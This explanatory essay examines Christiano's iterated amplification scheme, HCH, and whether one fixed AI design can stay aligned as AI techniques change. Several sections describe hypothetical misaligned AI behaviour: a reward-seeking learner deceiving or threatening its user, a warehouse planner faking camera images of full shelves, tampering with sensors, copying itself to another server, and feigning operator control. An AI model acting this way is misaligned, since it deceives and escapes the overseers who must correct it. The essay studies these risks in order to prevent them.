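# Iterated amplification: can one fixed AI design stay aligned as capabilities grow and techniques change?

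## What is iterated amplification?

Iterated amplification is a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for training powerful AI in repeated rounds. The main question about it is whether the resulting AI would keep trying to do what people want however capable it became. A separate question is whether the scheme would still help once engineers learned to build AI in a new way.

In each round, a person works with many copies of the current AI. The team is slower than a single copy but does better work, and engineers train a new AI to match the quality of that work. Copies of the new AI then replace the old ones in the team. Christiano developed the idea between 2016 and 2018, first at UC Berkeley and then at OpenAI.

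### The problem it addresses

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well a system did that the learning algorithm uses to adjust it. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a program can work out who won. For labelling photographs or driving a car, people can demonstrate or judge good performance. Neither source is enough for setting economic policy, designing a transit system or guarding a large computer network, because one person cannot do the task or take in enough of it to tell good work from bad. Waiting for results, such as several years of growth figures, gives a signal, but far too slowly for a system to learn much from it.

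In practice, engineers pick a stand-in they can measure. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using user satisfaction in place of long-run benefit to society. An AI trained hard to get high ratings may start to manipulate the people who give them, or keep up a false appearance of success. This problem gets worse as AI becomes more capable, because people who can no longer follow what an AI has done can only rate how its work looks to them, so training rewards it for looking good.

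In this proposal, Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant who buys apples for her employer because she believes he likes them is aligned even if he actually prefers oranges. She would not be aligned if she knew about his preference and bought apples anyway because the grocer pays her a commission. Knowledge and skill make an assistant more useful but not more aligned, and an aligned AI can still make serious mistakes, including building another AI that is not aligned.

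Christiano called this definition extremely imprecise. Nobody has a settled way to tell what a machine-learning system is "trying" to do, and it cannot be inferred from the system's training objective. Evolution, for example, optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet people do not generally aim at it. The definition also treats helping people work out what they value, and protecting their values from manipulation by other AIs, as matters of competence rather than alignment. Critics of this narrow usage have argued that these problems may be just as urgent.

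### The recursion

A single line states the scheme:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is the person, A[0] is the starting agent, and A[n] is the agent after n rounds. Amplify(H, A[n]) is the team of H, many copies of A[n], and aids such as a shared notebook. Distill trains a single agent, A[n+1], with this team as the overseer, meaning the source of the training signal. A[n+1] gives roughly the same answers as the team with much less computation.

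Accounts differ about A[0]. Christiano and colleagues start from an agent that answers at random, so the first team is no better than H alone and the agent simply learns from H. In another version, A[0] has already learned to imitate H at close to human level. In both versions, the hope is that alignment carries over from each agent to the next by induction, though neither step of the argument is guaranteed. If A[n] is aligned, then H and the copies of A[n] should make an aligned team. If the team is aligned, an agent that learns from it by sufficiently careful methods should be aligned too.

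A small puzzle shows how iterated amplification works. Eight lockers stand in a row, and each holds a slip with the number of a locker. No number appears twice. The slip in locker 3 reads 5, the slip in locker 5 reads 2, the slip in locker 2 reads 8, and the slip in locker 8 reads 7. A question gives a starting locker and a number of steps, where each step goes to the locker named on the current slip, and the answer is the final locker. A[0] can read a slip, so it can take one step. H knows only that any journey with an even number of steps splits into two equal halves.

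In the first round, H receives the question "Where do two steps from locker 3 lead?" H asks one copy of A[0] where one step from 3 leads, and the copy answers 5. H asks another copy where one step from 5 leads, gets 2, and reports 2 as the answer. Engineers store the original question with that final answer, collect many such pairs for other starting lockers, and train A[1] on them until it answers two-step questions directly.

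In the second round, H is asked where four steps from locker 3 lead. H asks a copy of A[1] for two steps from 3 and gets 2, then asks another copy for two steps from 2 and gets 7. H reports 7, and the pair "four steps from 3" and "7" goes into the training data for A[2]. H did no more work than in the first round, but the team answered a question twice as long. After six rounds, the agent can answer 64-step questions. Christiano and colleagues used a puzzle of this kind, with 64 numbers and up to 64 steps, as one of their five test tasks, but with a short program in place of H.

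The training data for A[2] pair questions with answers and contain no subquestions, so the agent may learn to reach an answer by a method H never used. Christiano and colleagues consider this important because solving a problem piece by piece is often much less efficient than solving it as a whole.

Their actual procedure also has no clean breaks between rounds. Four processes run side by side:

1. H answers sampled questions with help from the current agent, and the system records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
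2. A second model learns from those records to predict what H would ask and conclude.
3. This model, standing in for H, answers many more questions together with the agent.
4. The agent trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

The stand-in is meant to save human time. It only has to learn how H splits questions and combines answers, which should take much less data than learning to solve the whole task.

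Unlike the locker example, the tasks that motivate iterated amplification require a lot of judgement. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a collection of servers and routers. A person could split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Further splitting would eventually produce questions a person can answer unaided, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The method therefore assumes that people can do very small instances of the task and that they can break any larger piece into clear smaller ones. The second assumption is much more doubtful, since a person who can spot a suspicious line in a log may have no idea how to divide up the search for an entirely new kind of attack.

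### HCH, the idealised limit

If the rounds continued forever and each new agent imitated its team perfectly, the result would be what Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first posted in January 2016, defines it through a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. For a 64-step locker question, HCH is a tree of 63 Hughs who each split a journey in half, with 64 one-step questions at the bottom. A[6] has to give the same answer immediately and without help.

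No real training run could reach HCH, because doing so by imitation would take unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time (Hubinger, 2020, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*). HCH is useful in arguments about iterated amplification because, if HCH itself would give bad or harmful answers, training an agent to approximate it more closely doesn't help.

Readers of the post noticed a gap in the definition. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, so does each of his copies, and nobody answers anything. So Hugh has to ask questions that are in some sense smaller than the one he received. Where questions can lead back to themselves, more than one pattern of answers fits the definition, and some are unpleasant. One commenter imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH is not unique in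 such cases, and wrote that ruling out a bad pattern would take work.

The name HCH covers two versions of the idea. Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, calls the plain tree "weak HCH". In "strong HCH", the copies can also write to one another directly and share an external memory. By 2018, Christiano used "HCH" alone to mean the strong version. In both cases, the trained agent is an ordinary learned system, and only the team during amplification resembles HCH.

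### The analogy with AlphaGo Zero

The loop of improving an agent and then training it on the improvement had already worked in the board game Go. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a DeepMind program that learned the game without human games to copy. The program combined an initially untrained neural network with a search algorithm, which looks ahead through possible moves, and played against itself. Training adjusted the network to predict both the moves and the eventual winner. The improved network made the search stronger, and the stronger search produced better games for the next round of training. After three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

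Christiano drew the comparison in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which he posted on 19 October 2017, one day after DeepMind's announcement. The search corresponds to amplification because it runs the network repeatedly, across 1,600 steps for each move, and selects a better move than the network would alone. Training the network to predict the search's choice corresponds to distillation. In the puzzle above, H's halving of the journey plays the same role as search in Go.

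Go has an exact rule for who has won, but iterated amplification has no equivalent rule for what makes an answer good. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the 2019 republication of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, pointed out that somebody wins a simulated game even when both sides play at random, so the network always has a fact to learn from. In iterated amplification, the standard for a good answer is implicit in how H splits the question and combines the pieces, which depends on H's values as well as H's knowledge. If H and the copies share a mistake about what a good answer looks like, there is no final score to reveal it. Christiano granted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said that this had been part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

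The two kinds of amplification also differ, because tree search is a fixed, well-understood algorithm, while a person who delegates work to assistants makes new choices at each step. Christiano wrote that using tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not keep an AI aligned. He hoped instead to let an agent that already "wants" to be aligned think for longer.

### More than repeated imitation

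According to Zhu's FAQ, imitation mainly gets each new agent started, and most of the assurance that the agent is aligned has to come from elsewhere. The locker example and the Go analogy can both give the impression that the scheme consists of imitating the team, enlarging it and imitating it again, which the FAQ calls a common misconception. Each imitation would lose some detail, so after a hundred rounds there would be little reason to trust the result.

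The new agent learns mostly from reward. It tries out actions and answers, the amplified team helps to score them, and training strengthens whatever scores well. The team also questions the agent, to any level of detail, about how it reached its conclusions, and penalises reasoning that seems designed to get round the agent's operators. This questioning takes a lot of work, so the team would do it on a random sample of cases and make the penalty severe, much as a tax authority does with audits. The FAQ also adds robustness training, in which a "red team" constructs situations that would tempt an agent into subversion, so that bad behaviour shows up in training rather than in use.

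All of this depends on the team staying ahead of the agent it examines. According to the FAQ, each round's new agent, A[n+1], should be stronger than A[n] but much weaker than the team of H and many copies of A[n]. With that margin, the team could hope to see through a bad plan, but it would still need honest explanations to work from. The FAQ says nothing guarantees that the reasons an agent gives match the process that produced its answer, and it lists extracting useful information from a learned system's reasoning among the major open problems.

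Iterated amplification had a reward-based version from early on. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano defined one variant in which the agent predicts what a person would say after consulting it, and another in which the agent maximises that person's evaluation. His intuition was that the maximising variant could probably match the full ability of the underlying learning algorithm and that the predicting variant probably could not. That is a strong reason to use reward, but reward also brings back part of the original problem, because an agent trained to score highly with its overseer can gain by misleading the overseer, an incentive that a pure imitator doesn't have.

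The misreading is understandable because the best-known publication describes only the simpler form. Christiano and colleagues trained their agent only to predict the team's answers. They left reward to future work but said they expected many important applications to need it. Hubinger calls the form without reward "imitative amplification" and treats it as one member of a family.

### Where the proposal came from

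The post on HCH dates from January 2016. A year later, the slides for *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017) described the whole loop under the heading of bootstrapping reward functions: an expert trains a weak agent, the two work together and think for longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats. The AlphaGo Zero post followed in October 2017. On 22 October 2018, OpenAI announced the first experiments and said the idea was in its very early stages. A week later, Christiano began publishing the *Iterated Amplification* sequence (2018) on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. The sequence collected his earlier posts and contributions by others, and remains the fullest statement of the scheme.

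Two other proposals from the same year address the same difficulty. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) lists them with iterated amplification as promising but little tested. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, who has to follow only the points in dispute. Recursive reward modelling grew out of the research direction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). People train a model of their own judgements, which supplies the reward for training agents, and those agents then help people judge harder tasks.

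In the 2017 slides, Christiano presented the method as a way to make an aligned version of one kind of AI, model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward which actions to take without building an explicit model of its surroundings. He noted that anything beyond that would need more work, and that each possible kind of AI poses a different problem. Within a single kind, however, he said in 2018 that he hoped the method would keep working indefinitely as long as the AI design stayed the same.

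## What is supposed to keep working, and what is held fixed?

Christiano stated this hope in a comment thread, in reply to a direct question. In his post *Prize for probable problems*, on 8 March 2018, he had offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed (Christiano, 2018). He already knew of many possible problems and wanted to learn early whether any was fatal. He most wanted entries that took one problem, went through the plausible fixes, and showed that all of them failed.

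### The 2018 exchange

One commenter asked whether the approach had to scale indefinitely while preserving corrigibility, or only hold up until people "get our house in order." Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to keep its operators informed and able to correct it, and to treat its guesses about their wishes as provisional. The commenter wanted to know which objections mattered most. A flaw that appears only in an AI far beyond human ability would ruin a permanent solution but might never appear in a temporary one.

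Christiano answered that he hoped for a solution that would "scale indefinitely if you hold fixed the AI design". In practice, he expected people to face a sequence of different alignment problems, one for each technique for producing capable AI, such as model-free reinforcement learning or planning by search over a learned model of the world. He expected his approach to solve "just one" of these problems. He warned that people who had solved alignment could "still easily die" because their aligned AI failed to solve the next alignment problem.

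He also said that an argument for a capability ceiling, a level of ability beyond which further rounds of amplification add nothing, would definitely count for the prize. He expected a significant part of the work's value to come from cases where the scheme does have a ceiling, presumably because even a limited aligned AI would be useful. But he would feel "way more pessimistic" about the whole scheme if someone convinced him that it has one.

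Another comment suggested that "AI design" could mean the learning algorithm that turns training data into an agent, together with the algorithm the agent runs to answer questions. Under this reading, the design stays fixed between A[0] and A[6] in the locker puzzle, even though the agent's learned parameters change, the questions get longer, and engineers can add computing power in every round. The commenter thought this might make the problem easier to study, since researchers could look for limited versions that are corrigible with respect to some simple current technique, even if they aren't very competent.

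Christiano's other replies in the thread fit this reading. He wrote that he was trying to compete with the reinforcement learning algorithm itself, not with everything an agent trained by it might eventually do. Commenters questioned whether anyone can separate the two.

### Scalable with respect to what?

Christiano had explained what he meant by "scalable" in an earlier essay, *Scalable AI control*, which has the same title as his 2017 slides. "AI control" was his name for the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. He worried about a gap between how well AI can serve human values and how well it can serve other goals. Such a gap could open if engineers become very good at building systems that maximise an explicit reward, but nobody can express human values as an explicit reward.

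Christiano called a method scalable if it keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI becomes more capable. But he added that AI does not progress along a single scale, so it only makes sense to ask whether a method can handle a particular kind of progress. His easy examples were faster computers, better optimisation methods, and richer classes of models that are easier to optimise over. Researchers continually work on all of these, and he could imagine them doing so for a long time without changing the basic nature of the control problem.

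Ideally, a method would handle any future progress in AI. Christiano suggested approaching that ideal gradually, by considering first existing techniques that are still impractical, then specific capabilities AI might gain, and eventually developments nobody has anticipated. He thought foreseeable progress was hard enough to handle for now.

He had a simple test for systems that learn from explicit feedback. Engineers should imagine a learner that is better at getting a high score, and ask whether their method would still work or whether it relies on the learner being weak. In the limit, they can imagine a learner that, in any situation x, picks the output y with the highest possible reward R(x, y), however strange that output is.

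No real system could do this, but the test is useful because it removes every safeguard that depends on the learner failing to find something. Suppose an honest report scores 8 points and a clever forgery scores 9. A weak learner may never discover how to produce the forgery, so the method looks fine in trials. The ideal learner produces it every time, and each improvement in the learning algorithm brings real systems closer to doing the same.

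Christiano credited this way of thinking to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research organisation. His own version assumes that reinforcement learning, broadly defined, will remain the dominant way to build AI, and that nobody will get any better at designing rewards. He thought the first assumption was plausible but unlikely to hold, and the second implausible. He guessed that doing nothing would be enough, because people might learn to build AI that does what they want by the time they can build AI that does anything impressive.

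He made the assumptions anyway because he wanted to find useful work. An engineer designing safety features for a future car can't assume that the car will already have every sensible one, since inventing them is the engineer's job. A method that fails the test might therefore be harmless in practice if progress takes a more convenient path, but its safety depends on which path progress takes.

### Two methods that do not scale

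Christiano's first example is a reinforcement learner whose user presses a button to reward it when it satisfies a request. Over time, the learner should get good at understanding and satisfying requests. Christiano thought this would be fine for the systems of the time, but it gets worse as the learner improves, for two reasons. If the learner becomes a world-class party planner, the user can no longer tell the best plan from one that merely sounds best, so the learner has to produce the one that sounds best. The user's satisfaction also matters to the learner only because it leads to button presses, so the learner may deceive or threaten the user to get more of them.

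The same learner would be much more effective at a goal that fits its reward directly. Christiano wrote that if its income depended on planning parties, it would apply all of its skill to throwing the most profitable party. He worried that someone who wants a good party could use only part of the skill the learner would apply to making money.

OpenAI later described a similar limit in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. The commentary *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* quotes the company's announcement of a new alignment team. In it, OpenAI argued that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than they are, so its current alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence".

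Christiano's other example is a car that learns to drive by copying a human driver. Engineers record what the car's sensors detect and what the driver does, and train a model to predict the driver's next action. Even a driver who expects the car ahead to brake takes hundreds of milliseconds to react to its brake lights, so the model learns the same delay. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 14 metres in half a second. A better learning algorithm would only copy the delay more precisely. Engineers could get better driving from the same algorithm by instead rewarding the system for avoiding crashes, driving smoothly and arriving quickly.

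The copied driver may be perfectly aligned and lacks the particular danger of the reward-seeking party planner. It still fails the test because it falls further behind as other AI improves, and people who want the best driving will stop using it. Iterated amplification is meant to avoid both failures by using an overseer intended to improve along with the agent and outperform a person working alone. Whether either advantage lasts through many rounds is a separate question.

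### How much new work is allowed?

Engineers can rarely apply an algorithm to a radically different setting without changing it, so a definition of "scalable" that allowed no changes would be useless. Christiano considered it a great result if a method made future AI systems only 1% harder to deploy, or if applying an existing AI technique to a new problem took only a constant amount of extra work. He objected to methods that depend on insights nobody has had yet, on an unknown and possibly large amount of extra work, or on work that is large compared with all of AI research.

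In the same essay, he wrote that researchers should not be satisfied with methods that require "continuous innovation" to keep pace with AI. This seems to conflict with his 2018 answer. If each new technique brings a new alignment problem, and iterated amplification solves only one of them, someone has to find a new solution each time.

Christiano's definition removes part of the conflict, because it ties scalability to a particular kind of progress. Iterated amplification could therefore be fully scalable within one technique but not across techniques. Suppose engineers keep the same learning algorithm and make the neural network a thousand times larger. If iterated amplification is scalable in the sense he hoped for, they can run it again without new ideas. But if they add a learned model of the world and a search over possible plans, they may need to discover how to make those parts safe,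 which is the dependence on unknown insights that he wanted to avoid.

Researchers wanted a scalable method so that safety would no longer depend on their keeping up with the people who make AI more capable. With the design held fixed, they would still have to keep up, but only with new techniques. That is a large improvement if a new technique arrives every thirty years, but a much smaller improvement if it arrives every two.

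Some researchers do not see the need for repeated work on alignment as a serious weakness. *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who argues that alignment is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He believes no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a lot of capital and improve relatively slowly during training, and progress has so far been very smooth. If so, people would have time to notice a failure and learn from it.

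If he is right, a sequence of alignment problems is much like the sequence of problems engineers face in any other field. But the argument depends on every failure being recoverable, and even small risks add up over a long sequence. As a hypothetical example, if each of ten new techniques carried an independent 5% chance of an unrecoverable failure, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 40%. Christiano assumes that some failures are unrecoverable when he remarks that people could solve alignment once and still die.

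### Secure, competitive and scalable

In February 2017, Christiano listed scalability as one of three requirements he thought should guide alignment research. He called the others "secure" and "competitive". He acknowledged that the three together were extremely demanding and ruled out most research programmes.

A secure method works even when circumstances are as unhelpful as possible. Engineers usually test software by trying it, but Christiano thought this was a poor way to do alignment research, because software that works well enough in ordinary use often breaks when someone attacks it. He wanted researchers to act as if nature were an adversary, and to support their methods with argument and analysis as well as experiments. He did not expect AI to perform well in the worst case, but he hoped it would never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while they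 remained in physical control of the hardware and the training process.

A competitive method produces AI that is about as capable and efficient as anything engineers could build without it. Christiano pointed out that avoiding unsafe AI is easy if performance doesn't matter, because one can build a spreadsheet instead. In his strict version of competitiveness, an aligned AI would not need special engineering for each field of use, or much more data and computation than AI built without the method, and its developers could use whichever techniques they liked.

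He had two reasons for being so strict. First, if safe AI is less efficient, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the greatest risk of catastrophe, unless governments can prevent it. National regulation would be difficult, and international agreement harder still, because any country that held its industry back could fall behind one that did not. Second, researchers who accept a small shortfall in competitiveness are likely to underestimate it, because it is fairly easy to see that a method is not fully competitive but very hard to see by how much.

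In the 2017 requirements, Christiano wanted methods that work across an extremely large range of techniques. He reasoned that a method that covers every case researchers can foresee is more likely to cover the ones they can't. Holding the AI design fixed gives up that reason to expect a solution to keep working when a new technique appears.

One reader of the requirements doubted that they were necessary for a good outcome. The reader argued that they might be impossible to meet and that researchers might be unable to establish this, so years of work could produce no answer. AI systems might also be robust enough in practice never to fail catastrophically, even if no one could prove it. Christiano held that if the requirements can't be met, the first job is to understand clearly why. That knowledge would be valuable, but the reader thought pure thought might not provide it, and Christiano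 gave no date or result at which researchers should stop trying.

### The aligned counterpart

In his 2017 slides, Christiano proposed judging competitiveness against a benchmark AI, a capable system made from known ingredients with no guarantee that it is aligned. Researchers would then look for its "aligned analog", a version that is aligned and nearly as efficient. Both properties must also hold as the ingredients improve, which is again the scalability requirement. When he says that each possible AI poses a different problem, he means the problem of finding its aligned analog.

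Christiano illustrated the idea with the first lines of a computer program, which import a reinforcement learning algorithm from a module named "capabilities" and define a function named "hopefully_aligned_agent" that takes a human expert as its input. He left the body of the function as an ellipsis. The alignment method would go there, and it would use the learning algorithm without depending on how the algorithm works inside. If someone invents a better reinforcement learning algorithm, engineers can put it into the module and run the same program.

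The condition "hold fixed the AI design" excludes a planner, for example, because a planner would also need a learned model of the world and a search algorithm. The program has no place for these, so using a planner would mean writing a different function.

By March 2018, Christiano's long-term goal for the field had become finding an aligned counterpart for each powerful AI technique, as he wrote in *Prize for probable problems*. He was working on counterparts for two techniques: model-free reinforcement learning, and planning in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. He thought these were the most likely forms of powerful AI in the short term and particularly hard to align. He also thought that work on them would probably uncover methods that apply much more widely. For the time being, he was not trying to compete with any other kind of AI.

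He described how engineers could use a safe alternative whenever they would otherwise have used a dangerous technique. If they found some other way to make their AI more powerful, such as an AI design in a message from aliens (one of his examples), they would have to deal with that separately.

Any claim that the counterpart is nearly as good needs a fair comparison, and human values may be harder to satisfy than other goals. An AI that has to make people flourish could do worse than an equally skilled one that has to make paper clips. Christiano proposed comparing AI systems on intermediate goals that are useful for almost any final goal, such as earning money or protecting their computers. He expected most catastrophes to happen because AI fails to pursue such goals effectively on people's behalf, so closing the gap on these goals would help even if the final goals remained difficult.

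### Why two techniques need different repairs

Engineers control a model-free agent mainly through its reward, and Christiano's slides accordingly name producing a reward function as the key challenge.

Even here, a trustworthy reward is not quite enough. The slides also list robust learning, because an agent can do well throughout training and then behave badly in a new situation, and semi-supervised learning, which lets an agent learn from many examples when the overseer has scored only a few. The person, the agent and extra thinking time must also together outperform the agent alone while remaining aligned. But these requirements all concern what the agent learns from the reward and how the overseer produces it. The technique has no separate model of the world or explicit search to worry about.

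A planner does. Shortly after announcing the prize, Christiano described one in detail as a benchmark for his own work. Engineers train its parts in parallel:

1. A world model learns to predict what the AI will observe after each action. Its training data are the actions the AI has taken and the observations that followed.
2. A reward model learns to predict people's scores. People look at sequences of actions and predicted observations, chiefly the ones that seem most promising to the system, and rate them.
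3. A policy learns to suggest good actions, and a value function learns to estimate how well things will go from a given point. Both learn from a search that looks ahead through possible actions, uses the world model to predict their effects, and uses the reward model to score the results.

In use, the policy and the value function guide a further search, and the AI takes the best action it finds. Christiano thought that with very large neural networks, such a system could decisively outcompete people, because it could search through long sequences of actions for the ones people would rate most highly.

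People's ratings of those sequences become a problem as plans get more complicated, because people lose track of why the AI takes each action and can judge only whether the predicted observations look good. Suppose the planner runs a warehouse that people watch through a camera. It considers one plan in which the AI fills the shelves and another in which the AI makes the camera show a picture of full shelves. The world model correctly predicts the same image for both plans, and if people can't follow the thousands of small actions involved, they give both the same score. The search will then select the picture if that is easier or more reliable than filling the shelves.

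Wiser judges alone would not solve this problem, because they still could not distinguish between two plans that look the same in everything they can understand. They need a world model that represents what is happening in the warehouse in a form they can query, but the planner described here predicts only observations.

The search makes this problem worse because it looks for plans that score highly. Christiano's examples of covert plans include the AI working with an outside attacker who tampers with the sensors, and setting up a copy of itself on another server to help. He thought such plans would be very hard for people to detect, even in an AI of human ability. A model-free agent could also learn to deceive its overseers, but the planner explicitly examines possible deceptions and picks the one with the best predicted rating.

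He considered two ways to write a better reward and expected both to fail. People could reward the AI for keeping them in control, but they can observe only whether they seem to be in control. A clever AI could give them that impression while keeping control for itself. Or they could reward it for making the world good, but then they would have to judge the whole state of the world in the far future.

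The learned policy and value function could also go wrong even if the reward were right. Many different networks would score well on the training examples, and some would pursue goals other than the intended one. Christiano expected training to produce a mixture of somewhat wrong goals and a practical reason to appear helpful. Such systems might behave well until circumstances changed and then fail together. The reward model could also give a very high score to a terrible outcome that never came up in training. People could correct the mistake once they saw it. But if an AI has to control its own observations to reach such outcomes, then after many corrections it might find them only by physically overpowering its operators.

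Christiano believed his research had a chance of producing a system nearly as good as this planner that did nothing terrible. He would replace unaided human judgement with amplification and add training methods that prevent the worst behaviour. For this to work, the training methods would have to reliably eliminate bad behaviour, including any caused by wrong goals inside a network. Amplification would have to be good enough for its tasks without adding much overhead. Researchers would also need a workable definition of bad behaviour, and his leading candidate was behaviour that is not corrigible.

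In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano described one of amplification's tasks as building a competitive model of the world in which an amplified person can detect incorrigible behaviour. In the warehouse, the team would need to be able to ask what is on the shelves and get the AI's real best guess, and the model would have to predict events about as well as the planner's original model. The aligned version must also search for good plans, since it would be weaker than the benchmark without search. He said that doing this search without introducing misalignment was part of the problem he was trying to solve.

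He listed the world model among the obstacles that might "totally kill" his approach. On closer inspection, amplification might not avoid the fundamental problems that MIRI studied, and it might work only after people understood much more deeply how effective thinking works.

The two techniques therefore share part of their alignment problem. Progress in producing a trustworthy reward or preventing bad behaviour in new situations would help with both, which supports Christiano's hope that his methods would apply widely. The world model and the search need their own solutions, which even an excellent reward for a model-free agent would not provide.

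### How much may alignment cost?

Overhead is the extra resources the aligned counterpart needs compared with the unaligned original. A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* asked how much overhead would doom the approach, counting both training time and human input, and recalled that Christiano had wanted a reasonable constant overhead. Christiano replied that he was aiming for the stricter goal of sublinear overhead, where the extra resources grow more slowly than those the unaligned AI needs, so that as a proportion they fall towards zero.

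Let C be the resources the unaligned AI requires, in any unit. If the extra resources required are C^0.8, the proportional overhead is C^0.8 / C = C^−0.2. The table compares this with two cases that Christiano would have found discouraging or worse.

| Extra cost | Overhead at C = 10^6 | Overhead at C = 10^10 | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| C^0.8 | 6.3% | 1% | This is the aim |
| C | 100% | 100% | Pessimistic, but not doomed |
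| C^1.2 | about 1,580% | 10,000% | Doomed |

If an unaligned system costs $10 billion, its aligned counterpart would cost $10.1 billion under the first rule and $20 billion under the second. A company or government might pay the extra $100 million without much argument, but an extra $10 billion gives it a strong reason to skip the safety work, and that reason gets stronger as systems become more expensive. Christiano said that proof of a constant overhead, such as one or ten times the cost of the unaligned AI, would qualify for the prize, and that how pessimistic he would be depends on the size of the multiple.

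The standard concerns the long-run trend, so a method can meet it and still be far too expensive for a long time. If the original system costs C and alignment adds 1,000 times C^0.8, the extra cost is sublinear. But it is about 63 times the original cost at C = 10^6, 10 times at C = 10^10, and equal to it only at C = 10^15. If dangerous AI arrived before C reached that level, the favourable trend would be little help.

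Most of the overhead of iterated amplification should fall on training. One commenter explained that the distilled agent uses the same kind of learned system as an unaligned agent, so it can cost the same to run. The expensive part is the amplified team's work during the training of each new agent. This matters for competition because a company trains a system once but may run it billions of times.

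Christiano's 2017 version of the standard also counted alignment research as a cost. Researchers would do most of this work once for each technique, so its share of total spending would shrink as AI systems using that technique grew. Each new technique would require another round of research. The share could still fall towards zero if every round cost about the same while spending on AI kept rising, but not if the problems became harder as quickly as the systems became more expensive.

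## What counts as a new technique?

The work needed to keep AI aligned in the long run depends on what counts as a new technique, because that determines how many techniques there are. If every change to a neural network counts, iterated amplification solves one problem among hundreds. If a technique includes everything a trained agent might learn to do, iterated amplification has to solve all of those problems at once. Christiano's 2018 claim holds only if the count is somewhere in between, and a commenter on *Prize for probable problems* could not see where such a count would come from.

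### An agent that can run any algorithm

The doubt arose in an exchange about creative insight. People often can't explain how they reached a new idea, so they can't split the work into steps for assistants. The commenter wondered how amplification would keep up with a reinforcement learner that had developed its own ways of finding ideas. Christiano answered that if a reinforcement learner can learn to be creative, amplification can too. He thought the hard part was doing the necessary search without introducing harmful goals. The commenter then asked him to define precisely what the scheme had to cover.

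The commenter argued that a powerful reinforcement learner will presumably learn to reason with symbols and carry out arbitrary computations, either inside its network or on an attached general-purpose computer. It could then emulate any other AI, or modify itself into one. So in one natural sense of "compete", competing with reinforcement learning means competing with every type of AI. The commenter assumed that Christiano meant something narrower, but saw "no clear dividing line" between an agent's learned thinking and an AI technique it is emulating.

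Suppose a shipping company uses model-free reinforcement learning to train an agent to run its fleet. At first the agent repeats whatever route choices earned reward in similar conditions. Later it writes a program that models the ports and the weather and searches through thousands of possible schedules. The agent is now using a planner that the company's engineers never built, and Christiano treats planning as a separate technique with its own alignment problem.

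If the planner counts as part of reinforcement learning, the condition "hold fixed the AI design" restricts nothing, because a fixed design can turn into any other. The scheme would then have to cover any technique that an agent might one day invent. If the planner does not count, engineers need a rule that excludes it without also excluding the ordinary thinking that makes the agent useful.

### Competing with the algorithm

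Christiano first limited the comparison to the two techniques in his post, model-free reinforcement learning and AlphaZero-style planning. The aligned counterpart of each has to match only the optimisation that the training algorithm does (its search for whatever scores best), not "all optimization that the RL agent will eventually decide to do".

Matching the training algorithm is still a large task. Another commenter sketched how amplification might do this, using the example of finding a string of zeros and ones that meets some condition. There are 1,024 strings of length 10 and about a million of length 20, so a team that tries them all soon runs out of time. Instead, the team starts with short strings and distils an agent that learns which beginnings rarely lead to a solution. Copies of that agent then help the next team skip most of the longer strings. Commenters disagreed about whether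 such shortcuts would carry over from small problems to large ones.

For the shipping company, this means the aligned counterpart has to learn to route ships about as well as the original agent would after similar training, but it need not come with the planner that the original later wrote.

There is a good reason to draw the line here. An aligned agent that is nearly as capable as the original can also open a terminal and write a planner, so emulation gives the original no special advantage. But the aligned agent needs a planner that serves the company's real wishes. If nobody knows how to build one, the agent must go without, settle for something weaker, or risk using a planner that may not serve those wishes. An unaligned agent has less difficulty if its goal is easy to write as a score, such as profit.

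Christiano's reply therefore gives the scheme a definite task without settling who wins once both agents start building tools.

### A trustworthy human in the AI's place

Christiano also proposed a test for scope: a problem falls outside his scheme if it would still occur with a "secure human" in the AI's place. He wrote that an aligned AI might still need to do dangerous things, such as building a new AI or founding an organisation with a precise and unchangeable mission statement. Such a mission statement may force the organisation to do harm that its founder never wanted, whether the founder was a person or a machine.

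The word "secure" matters because a persuasive stranger can turn an ordinary person against an employer. If the test used an ordinary person, the scheme wouldn't have to stop an AI from falling for the same trick. Christiano clearly didn't intend that. In his essay *Universality and security amplification*, he calls a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating an "attack", and he wants amplification to produce groups that are harder to attack than any of their members. A secure human is presumably someone no attack works on.

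The test works well in simple cases. If the fleet agent sends ships into a storm because its weather data are out of date, the scheme does not have to prevent the mistake, since a trustworthy manager with the same data would make it too. But a trustworthy manager would report delays, so if the agent hides them because its reward came from the owner's ratings, the scheme does have to prevent that.

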